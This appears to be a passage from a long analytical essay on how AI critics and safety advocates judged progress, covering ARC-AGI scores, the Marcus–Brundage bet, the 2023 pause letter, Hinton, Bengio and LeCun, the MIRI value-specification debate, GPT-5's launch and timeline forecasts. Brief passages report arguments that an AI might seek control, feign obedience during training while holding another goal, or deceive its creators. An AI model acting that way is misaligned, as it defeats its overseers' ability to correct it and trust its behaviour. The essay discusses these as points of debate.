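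ARC Prize's *Results*, from the organization that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, gives the latest scores.

| Test | Early result | Best score by November 20, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98.5% (several models) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24% (best 2025 contest entry) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.43% (GPT-5.5, spring 2026) | 100% (GPT-6.2) |

The newer tests seem to measure something that the first did not. In November 2026, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Such a large drop would be surprising if Chollet had only made the same puzzles more laborious. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays from the spring and found, for example, that a model could correctly identify what one action did but misunderstand the game as a whole.

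Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was faster than Chollet expected. In February 2026 he had predicted that the leading models would master it in about a year, and had warned that scores would climb quickly if companies targeted the test. GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% in July. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* describes this result as poor compared with people, who could solve the games without much trouble, but astonishing compared with other models. In early September GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought his AGI forecast forward.

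Astra's 99.9% came from one of two test harnesses, the software that passes a model each new screen of a game and returns its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. In the second harness, which also preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, Astra scored 99.9% and cost less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced the higher figure.

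Constantin (2026) objected to this in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. But the second harness gave no hints about the games. It restored a kind of memory that human players already have, and even Astra's lower score was eight times GPT-5.6's score from two months earlier. The objection does apply to comparisons between Astra's 99.9% and a rival's score in the standard harness. ARC Prize decided to publish both scores from then on, with labels.

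ARC Prize also admitted that one of its hypotheses had failed. Before the launch, it had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even when the AI won. But on 96% of levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player among the roughly 500 members of the public ARC Prize had tested. The organization called this a "material milestone" but denied that Astra was AGI. It had said in March, before this result, that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

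Marcus agreed that the score was impressive but no proof of AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) also found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI system used symbolic models of the world, an approach he had urged for nearly a decade. Astra had kept notes in a compact shorthand for positions, rules and plans. This fits his old view that good reasoning needs explicit symbols. It fits the nativism of his 2020 essay much less well, because ARC Prize reports that the model made up the notation while it played. Marcus noted that outsiders don't know how the system works, so OpenAI may have built in more structure than is visible. Still, if Astra had failed, he could have blamed the lack of a symbolic world model, and he has not said what result would have counted against him.

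### The bet on ten tasks

Ten days after the o3 announcement, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. Under the terms in Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus would then give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice; otherwise Brundage would give $20,000 to one of Marcus's choice. As an ordinary wager, this would make sense for Brundage only if he were at least 91% sure of winning (20,000 ÷ 22,000). But both men promised to donate in any case, so the result decides only who picks the charities. Soon after the bet began, 54 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*).

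*2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's prediction that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. In September 2026 he wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. "Unmet" in the table is his verdict at that time.

| Task | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | Unmet; the terms set no number of films or pass mark |
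| Answer questions about a new novel | Unmet; the terms ask for reliable answers but give no error rate |
| Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality | Unmet; obvious inventions count as failure |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Unmet, but models have since reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3's small games |
| Write persuasive legal briefs | Unmet; no invented cases allowed |
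| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Unmet; joining existing libraries together does not count |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books | Unmet; depends on the judges' taste |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | Unmet; depends on the judges' taste |
| Make Nobel-caliber discoveries with little human help | The Riemann proof may be important enough, but a mathematician guided it |
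| Turn written proofs into a form that a computer can check | Much closer since the Riemann proof; success means 20 papers out of 20 |

Marcus made his count before the autumn's mathematical results. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes some of these results, including the machine-checked Riemann proof, which bears directly on the last task.

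His count also uses a stricter standard than the bet does. Under the bet, a task only has to be technically feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, and the judges may not mark it as failed just because nobody has tried it. Showing a model twenty new films and questioning it about them would take far less money and work than that. Several of the easier tasks may therefore be untried, and "no AI has succeeded" does not establish whether they are feasible.

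The total of eight is also demanding because Marcus and Brundage classed four of the ten tasks as pushing the limits of the most proficient humans. They judged that four others suit ordinary adults and two require experts, so a system that did everything an ordinary adult or an expert could do would score six and lose. One reader commented that Marcus had probably got a good deal. But Brundage accepted the terms, and both men agreed beforehand that eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

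They have since changed one task, making it easier for AI. The original proof challenge covered arbitrary proofs from the literature. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it, he and Davis, who had devised it, agreed to limit it to papers that rely on results already in formal libraries, or within easy reach of them. Litt also made his own bet in 2025, against AI's ability to write a mathematics paper worthy of a prestigious journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reported in August 2026 that he had conceded it.

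### When a harder test is fair

The essay *Summits and Goalposts* compares progress in AI to climbing a mountain with false summits. People honestly believe that a task requires intelligence, and learn that something was missing only when a machine does it. The essay uses Lakatos's distinction between progressive and degenerating research programs to defend Chollet's successive tests as progressive, because with each one Chollet states in advance what a machine would have to do next. A critic who only adds reasons why the latest success does not count is working in a degenerating program.

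Chollet does well on most of the five checks. He published his definition before any model came close to meeting it, conceded the o3 result at once, and shortened his AGI forecast when models solved ARC-AGI-3 early. These concessions probably did him little harm, though, because ARC Prize makes benchmarks, and a solved test brings it publicity and a reason to make the next one. He has also continued to believe that AGI has not arrived after three sets of puzzles, which would look suspicious if he had not said in 2024 what would change his mind.

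Marcus's lists are weaker tests. They had no pass mark, and he kept calling for a different approach after most of his original examples no longer supported it. But he conceded that individual answers had improved, and he had complained about unreliability from the start, so it is too strong to say that he simply moved the goalposts. The bet is a much better test because it names tasks, judges and a date, and he can lose it in public, though he would lose only $2,000.

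A harder test is sound science when the critic admits that machines passed the old one and can derive the new one from a standard stated earlier. Chollet's standard includes a comparison with ordinary people, who could solve the ARC-AGI-3 games without training. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself better. Very few people could improve an AI system or invent something important on request. If the next test requires either, and ARC Prize doesn't show that ordinary people can do it, a low score will no longer reveal the gap between AI and ordinary people that Chollet set out to measure.

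## ChatGPT and GPT-4: safety advocates and ethics critics divide in 2023

Marcus and Chollet judged language models by tests they had written, but most people judged them by trying ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, 2022, and then GPT-4, which followed on March 14, 2023. Until then, the idea that AI might escape human control had been discussed mostly by a small circle of researchers and forum writers. Six months after ChatGPT's release, the heads of leading AI companies signed a warning about extinction. Most ethics critics, who had wanted regulation for years, attacked the people now raising the alarm rather than welcoming them as allies.

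### Three public texts

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, dated its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) eight days after GPT-4's release. The letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write safety rules strict enough to make such systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI said it did not want to ban AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market. Nearly 32,000 people have signed the letter, but the labs did not pause.

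FLI cited the stochastic parrots paper in its first footnote as evidence that AI poses "profound risks". The paper's listed authors, Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected on March 31. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of FLI's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, and said they had proposed them in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those recommendations. The opening summary of DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributes the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", which excludes machines acting on their own as a cause.

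In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell also said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. This was a fair criticism, since the letter called for a verifiable pause. She added that ignoring the harm AI is already doing is "a privilege that some of us don't have." Critics also had reason to ask about FLI's backers. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* put the Musk Foundation's 2021 contribution at about $4.2 million, which made the foundation FLI's largest listed donor.

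The third text was a single sentence, published on May 30. Goudarzi (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton among its more than 350 signatories. They declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

| Text | Dangers named | What the signatories wanted |
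|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control of civilization | A six-month pause, new regulators, audits, liability, watermarking, tracking of large computing clusters, money for safety research |
| Parrots authors' reply, March 2023 | Harms that people and companies already cause with automated systems | Transparency, accountability, watermarking, an end to exploitative labor practices |
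| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Human extinction | A priority equal to pandemics and nuclear war, with no specific measure |

The pause letter and the reply agree on more than their tone suggests. Both groups wanted watermarking and outside checks on the companies, and FLI wrote that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", which is consistent with Gebru's views. The groups disagreed about the pause and, above all, about why the companies needed outside checks.

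The extinction statement has almost nothing in common with the reply. Altman, one of the tech leaders FLI did not want to trust, signed the statement but not the pause letter. His choice fits the ethics critics' suspicion that companies like to talk about extinction because it requires nothing of them, but that suspicion doesn't fit the pause letter, which would have delayed OpenAI's work on its next model by at least six months.

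### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. All three examined the new systems in early 2023, and Bengio and Hinton changed their minds.

Hinton left Google that spring and said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. He had once thought this might take up to 50 years, but now tentatively predicted 5 to 20, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. One reason he gave was that copies of a model can learn separately and instantly share what they learn. In Fortune (2023), he compared the copies to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever any one of them learns. He was worried partly about bad actors and partly about the machines' own goals. Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What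 He’s Built*, quotes him as saying that almost any goal is easier to reach with more control, and that nobody knows how to stop an AI from wanting control.

Engineers could copy neural networks long before ChatGPT, so the new evidence behind Hinton's point about sharing was how much the copies could do. He was also quick to excuse the models' mistakes, and called their tendency to make things up "a signature of human memory", according to AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*. That is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks invented facts rule out intelligence. But if he treats good answers as evidence of intelligence and bad ones as evidence that a model resembles a person, no answer can count against him.

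Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google so that he could speak without involving the company, which he said had acted very responsibly. He told the *New York Times* that he regretted his life's work. His regret is probably better evidence of sincerity than his resignation, since at 75 he might soon have retired anyway, and leaving brought him a much larger audience.

Bengio's account is more useful, because he describes what he had believed beforehand. He had argued in his own papers that systems like these lacked ingredients needed for deliberate reasoning. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he says he responded to ChatGPT by looking for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language impressed him more. GPT-4 then reasoned visibly better, and he thought OpenAI had probably made no fundamental change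 and had only trained it for longer, with more computing power and more or better data. If the missing ingredients had been essential, that training should not have improved its reasoning so much. He had previously put human-level AI "decades to centuries" away, and now put it 5 to 20 years away with 90% confidence.

Bengio changed his mind more about when superhuman AI might arrive than about whether it would be dangerous. In 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of a superhuman AI whose goals differ from theirs. Bengio understood the argument but set it aside because such a system seemed distant. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, he could no longer dismiss it for that reason. He signed the pause letter, read more about safety, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

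Bengio kept his post and his research institute, so he lost less professionally than Hinton. He described the loss as one of identity, since he had built his career on the belief that his work was good for humanity. He told TIME that it was like learning you had been "building a bomb". A BBC headline claimed that he felt "lost", but he denied having told the BBC this. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote that he would really like someone to convince him not to worry. Counted from 2023, both men's forecasts cover 2028 to 2043, so it is too early to score them.

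LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, drew the opposite conclusion. He called language models an "off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI, arguing that they learn from text and cannot plan or understand how the physical world behaves. In June 2023 he told the BBC that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". He expected machines to surpass people eventually, but he thought that intelligence brings no desire to dominate and that engineers could decline to build something unsafe. Someone had forged his signature on the pause letter, along with Xi Jinping's.

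LeCun published his case for a different kind of AI in June 2022, before ChatGPT, so he did not invent it to defend Meta's products. But on Lex Fridman's podcast that January, he had said that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were soon answering that question correctly. One example can't refute his whole view, and he later staked his career on it by leaving Meta to build the kind of system he had been recommending. Still, he gave up only the example and kept his conclusion, whereas Bengio changed his forecast after a similar surprise.

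### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hanna and Bender argued the same in *Scientific American* that year. On this view, legislators have limited attention, and the time they devote to extinction leaves less for biased software and underpaid data workers. Many who hold it add that AI companies benefit, because talk of an imaginary machine draws attention away from their own conduct.

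*Big bang, low bar* answers the editorial with a rule from risk management: the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A 1% chance of losing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths. The rule is sound, and it shows that extinction deserves some attention if the chance is real, but it doesn't address the ethics critics' complaint that this attention is taken from other problems.

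Two political scientists at the University of Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), tested part of that complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

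The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines.

| Rating | Study 1: 3,000 people, US | Study 2: 3,000 people, US and UK | Study 3: 4,800 people, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
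| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

*Not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of these would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The one result that favors the distraction argument, the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, narrowly missed the corrected threshold (0.051 against 0.05). Three weeks later, a larger sample showed no such fall. Whatever they had read, people in Study 3 rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and thought the immediate harms more likely.

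This is good evidence against a simple version of the argument, in which people who read about extinction stop caring about bias. It can't show much about the version that ethics critics care about most, in which the dangers compete for parliaments' limited time and foundations' limited money. Participants rated each danger separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another. Five headlines are also very little compared with years of news coverage, and the experiments did not follow anyone over time. Hoes was careful to say in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, was less careful and took the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

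Government records would be a better test, but the little evidence that is easy to check is mixed. Britain devoted its November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park mainly to the most advanced models. A few days earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order that required reports on very large training runs and also addressed discrimination and workers' rights.

A related complaint is about what prominent people choose to discuss. At the NeurIPS research conference in late 2025, Bengio warned that future AIs might deceive their creators and that their owners might use them to sway public opinion. Futurism quotes the journalist Alex Reisner objecting that Bengio did not mention the fake videos already swaying it. Bengio had worked on discrimination and AI ethics since at least 2017, so he was not indifferent to present harms. But a survey of what listeners think doesn't address Reisner's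 complaint, which is about what Bengio left out.

Safety advocates now have a practical reason to talk more about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health problems raised concern about AI more than those about extinction. They want campaigners to shift their emphasis to these harms. An advocate who follows that advice is responding to evidence about audiences rather than about AI, so the change is coalition maintenance even if the new message is true.

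FLI's later campaigns show how hard it is to separate safety arguments from ethics arguments. In October 2023 it joined the youth group Encode Justice in a letter about both present harms and emerging threats. In September 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it, and more than 134,000 people signed the call. Its *Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 warns against replacing people and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions, much like the ethics critics' arguments. But FLI had already raised lost jobs and unelected tech leaders in the pause letter, so it has changed the order of its arguments more than their content.

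### What early safety writers had predicted

Safety advocates wanted everyone else to treat GPT-4 as evidence, and in October 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett asked whether they had done so themselves. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) addressed Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argued that GPT-4 should make them think alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend) was somewhat easier than they had thought.

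Barnett separated three things an AI might achieve: understanding what people value, reliably telling anyone who asks whether an outcome is good, and caring about those values and acting on them. He agreed that MIRI had always expected advanced AI to achieve the first, and he did not argue that GPT-4 had achieved the third. His argument was about the second, which MIRI had treated as a hard problem in its own right, called "value identification". GPT-4 was already answering moral questions about as sensibly as an ordinary person, and it usually did what users meant, even when that differed from their literal words.

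One of the texts in dispute is Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), in which a man in a wheelchair tries to save his mother from a burning building. He has an Outcome Pump, a device that makes any outcome he specifies more probable, and he tells it to increase her distance from the building's center. The gas main explodes and flings her body into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". Barnett also quoted a 2017 talk in which Soares described Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods a room because Mickey told it only to fill a cauldron. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI.

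Yudkowsky replied in the post's comments that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what humans would approve of. The hard part, he said, was getting the right values into its preferences. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Bensinger thought preferences were harder because reality "bites back" against false beliefs. An AI that is wrong about chemistry makes bad predictions, which training corrects, but an AI with bad values can be excellent at chemistry. Another commenter objected that trainers can penalize bad behavior just as they penalize bad predictions. Bensinger answered that an AI with some unrelated goal might work out that obedience served that goal for now. It would then behave exactly like an AI that shared its trainers' goal, so training would not favor one over the other.

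The older texts support each side on a different point. In a technical agenda that Barnett quotes, MIRI wrote that it was "not sufficient" to build systems smart enough to figure out the intended goals, because someone also had to make them pursue those goals. Yudkowsky and Bensinger therefore did not invent the distinction after GPT-4. But MIRI also counted specification as a separate difficulty, as Barnett said. On the same page of the agenda, MIRI called it implausible to write out human intentions in full for a machine, even for simple tasks, and proposed that machines learn them from data. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

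In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to his 2007 essay, complaining that people were misrepresenting it and that its example was not about an AI. He is right that the Outcome Pump has no mind and takes no instructions in English, so nobody can cite its failures as a prediction that AIs would misunderstand people. But readers had good reason to take the essay as a warning about specifying goals. It is full of genies of varying power and intelligence, and in a 2016 talk he had illustrated the difficulty of alignment with a fable about programmers who give an AI the wrong goal.

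MIRI's writers were wrong about the order in which AI would gain abilities. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people at science in general. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised a forum comment suggesting that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". But the commenter meant that AI would take less than a few decades to get from understanding language to controlling Earth's destiny, so that forecast is still open.

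How much GPT-4 should have changed safety researchers' minds depends on how much of the difficulty they had attributed to specifying human values and how much to getting an AI to care about them. Suppose that in 2016 a researcher gave the first problem a 30% chance of being solved in time and the second a separate 10% chance. If a good outcome requires solving both, its chance is 3%. If GPT-4 raises the chance of solving the first to 90%, the chance of a good outcome rises to 9%. That is three times as high, as Barnett would expect, but disaster is still 91% likely, as Yudkowsky would insist. Neither side gave such numbers, which is one reason they could argue at length without settling anything.

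Yudkowsky called the success of deep learning "a huge update against alignment success", because nobody can see how such systems reach their answers. He considered the central role of language models a small update in favor, much smaller than Barnett wanted. Bensinger admitted that MIRI should have been more explicit about the importance of getting an AI to adopt the intended goals in the first place. Looking back after a year, Barnett stood by his argument but thought he had worded it carelessly. The most useful contribution came from a commenter named Vojta Kovarik, who shared MIRI's view but said he would change his mind if users could not trick a language model into breaking its rules, even without extra filters on its inputs and outputs.

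A similar dispute broke out in the comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a LessWrong post that checks Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe against current models and argues that several of his claims have aged badly. One commenter remembered MIRI as predicting an AI that would improve itself to superhuman level within days or months, before anything comparable existed. He complained that people now called this a scenario they had merely not ruled out. Another pointed to a 2008 paper in which Yudkowsky explicitly declined to predict the speed, although he focused on the fastest cases. The post's author agreed to delete one section after a reader showed that it attacked a weaker argument than Yudkowsky's.

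## GPT-5: a disappointing release in August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Skeptics had been left to explain GPT-4's success, but the disappointing release of GPT-5 raised awkward questions for optimists who had promised a great leap and safety advocates who had feared one.

### What OpenAI promised and what it delivered

Sam Altman had done the most to raise expectations. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". Shortly before the launch he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon in *Star Wars*. At the launch he compared GPT-3 to a high school student, GPT-4o to a college student and GPT-5 to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything".

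GPT-5 was a good model by most measures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61* reported that it led on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. In difficult conversations about health, it made things up 1.6% of the time, versus 12.9% for OpenAI's earlier model o3. But it came second to xAI's Grok 4 on the first two ARC tests, and it did no better than o3 on several coding benchmarks.

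The launch went badly. GPT-5 combined a fast model with a slower one that reasoned step by step, and the software that chose between them did not work properly. OpenAI also withdrew its older models without warning and brought GPT-4o back after thousands of users signed a petition. On the prediction market Polymarket, OpenAI's chance of having the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% within an hour.

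The name GPT-5 made the disappointment worse. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* pointed out that OpenAI had taught people to expect each new number to mean a bigger model, much more computing power and a large jump in ability. GPT-5 was a refinement that OpenAI would once have called something like 4.5. OpenAI had released improvements continually since GPT-4, so users had already seen most of the progress under other names. GPT-5 was a large advance over the GPT-4 of 2023 but a small one over the best models of July 2025.

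### Claims of vindication

Two days after the launch, Marcus (2025), in *GPT-5*, called the model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". The model still broke the rules of chess and drew objects with their parts in the wrong places. He concluded that nobody "with intellectual integrity" could still believe that scaling alone would lead to AGI. He admitted one wrong prediction, that OpenAI would save the name for something remarkable and not "burn the brand name on something so mid". This was easy to concede because it reflected badly on OpenAI and made his own argument look stronger.

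GPT-5 was a poor test of that argument about scaling because, according to Transformer, it was not a significantly bigger model. Marcus also cited a study from Arizona State University that called step-by-step reasoning "a brittle mirage" outside the situations a model has trained on. He took this as proof about the latest models, but the researchers had trained small models from scratch in a controlled setting. He said the industry had hit the wall he described in 2022, but by that he meant "Real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others", which fits almost any pace of improvement.

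Newport gave a clearer account of why progress might slow, first in *The New Yorker* and then on his own site. In *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, he attributed the large improvements in GPT-3 and GPT-4 to OpenAI training larger models on more text. He wrote that this brought smaller gains after GPT-4, so companies turned to post-training, which improves a finished model at particular kinds of task. Newport compared the first stage to building a car and the second to souping it up. He expected post-training to yield better products but no more great leaps, and suggested that AI might be "basically as good as it’s going to be for a while". Later models could prove this forecast wrong.

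David Karpf was more interested in the investors. In *GPT5 and the end of naive AI futurism*, he argued that OpenAI could raise enormous sums only while people believed that each release was a sign of a far better one to come. He drew a steeply rising curve, then zoomed out to show that it was the lower half of an S, with a plateau to follow. He also predicted that critics would compare GPT-5 with what its promoters had promised, while promoters would compare it with GPT-4. He thought the first comparison was fair because the companies had set that standard themselves. He was right if the aim is to judge Altman's honesty, but a broken promise is weak evidence of how fast the technology is improving.

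The most powerful person to claim vindication was David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," he wrote on X that Saturday, in a post that Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reproduces. As he described the narratives, one company's model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a superintelligence. He gave several reasons for thinking that the opposite was happening:

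- The leading models had similar scores.
- Companies kept overtaking one another, which should be impossible once one of them has taken off.
- Models were specializing in different kinds of work, and none was becoming all-knowing.
- People still had to set the goals, supply the context and check the results, so predictions of mass unemployment were exaggerated.

The economist Tyler Cowen was pleased with GPT-5 but agreed with Sacks. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further and called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong".

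Sacks described the market accurately, but his facts were weak evidence against *AI 2027*, the forecast that safety advocates were discussing most that summer. In this scenario, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI systems take over AI research in 2027. Someone who fully accepted it would still have expected several companies to be competing closely in August 2025. The close race did count against predictions that a single company would be far ahead by then. Sacks also wrote that the situation "could change", a caution missing from Krishnan's verdict.

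### The safety side responds

The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the reaction to GPT-5 with the panic over DeepSeek. In January 2025 the Chinese company had released r1, a good model that was still behind the best American ones, and many people decided that China had caught up. In August, he argued, people made the opposite mistake by taking a clumsy launch and an unfortunate name as proof that AI had stopped improving. He worried that officials in Washington would stop preparing for AGI. But he noted that Sacks had held the same views since joining the administration, and that GPT-5 only gave him a new talking point. If so, the release can't have changed policy much through Sacks.

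Transformer shared this worry, expecting the most serious result of the launch to be a "false sense of security" among people like Sacks. It countered that GPT-5 fitted METR's task-length trend perfectly.

METR's own figures bear this out. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers fitted a curve to each model's results. In simplified form the curve is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ]

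Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, *b* sets how quickly a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon, the task length at which its chance of success is 50%. In March 2025 the best model's horizon was about an hour. It would have reached about 1.6 hours by August if it had doubled every seven months, METR's long-run rate, or about 2.4 hours if it had doubled every four months. METR measured GPT-5's horizon at about 2.3 hours, so people who based their forecasts on this trend had no reason to push them back because of GPT-5.

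Four months later the journalist Garrison Lovely asked 20 people who work on AI safety and governance whether events had changed their minds. Most now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before, he reported in an article for *MIT Technology Review*, whose opening appears in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. Their support for regulation had not weakened. Stuart Russell told Lovely that the case for concern "isn’t about imminence", and Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that even AGI within 30 years would justify a great deal of work now.

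Russell can fairly say this of himself, since the argument of *Human Compatible* does not depend on a date, but it isn't true of everyone on his side. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), published in *The Atlantic* two weeks after GPT-5's release, quotes Nate Soares as saying "We’ve run out of time" to build adequate safeguards. Max Tegmark, the president of FLI, said the world was "two years away from something we could lose control over". Both based their case on the danger being close, and neither sounded as if GPT-5 had made him think there was more time. Safety advocates who use a close date to demand urgent action should ask for somewhat less urgency when that date moves further away.

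Lovely's interviewees thought that policymakers in Washington were overreacting to a short-term disappointment. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, called the posts by Sacks and Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest". GPT-5 did not end legislators' interest in AI safety, however. The month after the launch, California passed SB 53, the first major American law on the subject.

### Whose timelines moved, and by how much

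Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organization Redwood Research, had written earlier that there were good arguments for expecting very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) acknowledged that this had not happened. Progress had sped up without any very large jump, as the time horizon's doubling time fell from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135 days in 2025. He could learn from GPT-5's failure to reach eight hours because he had described the faster path beforehand.

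The *AI 2027* team has published the most detailed record of changing timelines. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that when the team began writing, the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thought an event was 50% likely. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, so the year in the title was never a consensus forecast.

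The table uses two later milestones. An AI company has an "automated coder" when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. It has a "superhuman AI researcher", which is harder to build, when it would rather rely on AI alone for its research than on the best human team without AI.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder in late 2029 | Automated coder in early 2032 |
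| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid 2028 | Automated coder in mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 |

Lifland's median therefore moved about two years later during 2025, although an automated coder is a slightly easier milestone than the one he had used before. GPT-5 can't explain the whole shift, because the team also rebuilt its forecasting model. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved both men's dates about a year and a half earlier, citing new METR measurements and the quality of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, among other reasons. In August the AI Futures Project estimated that real progress was 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

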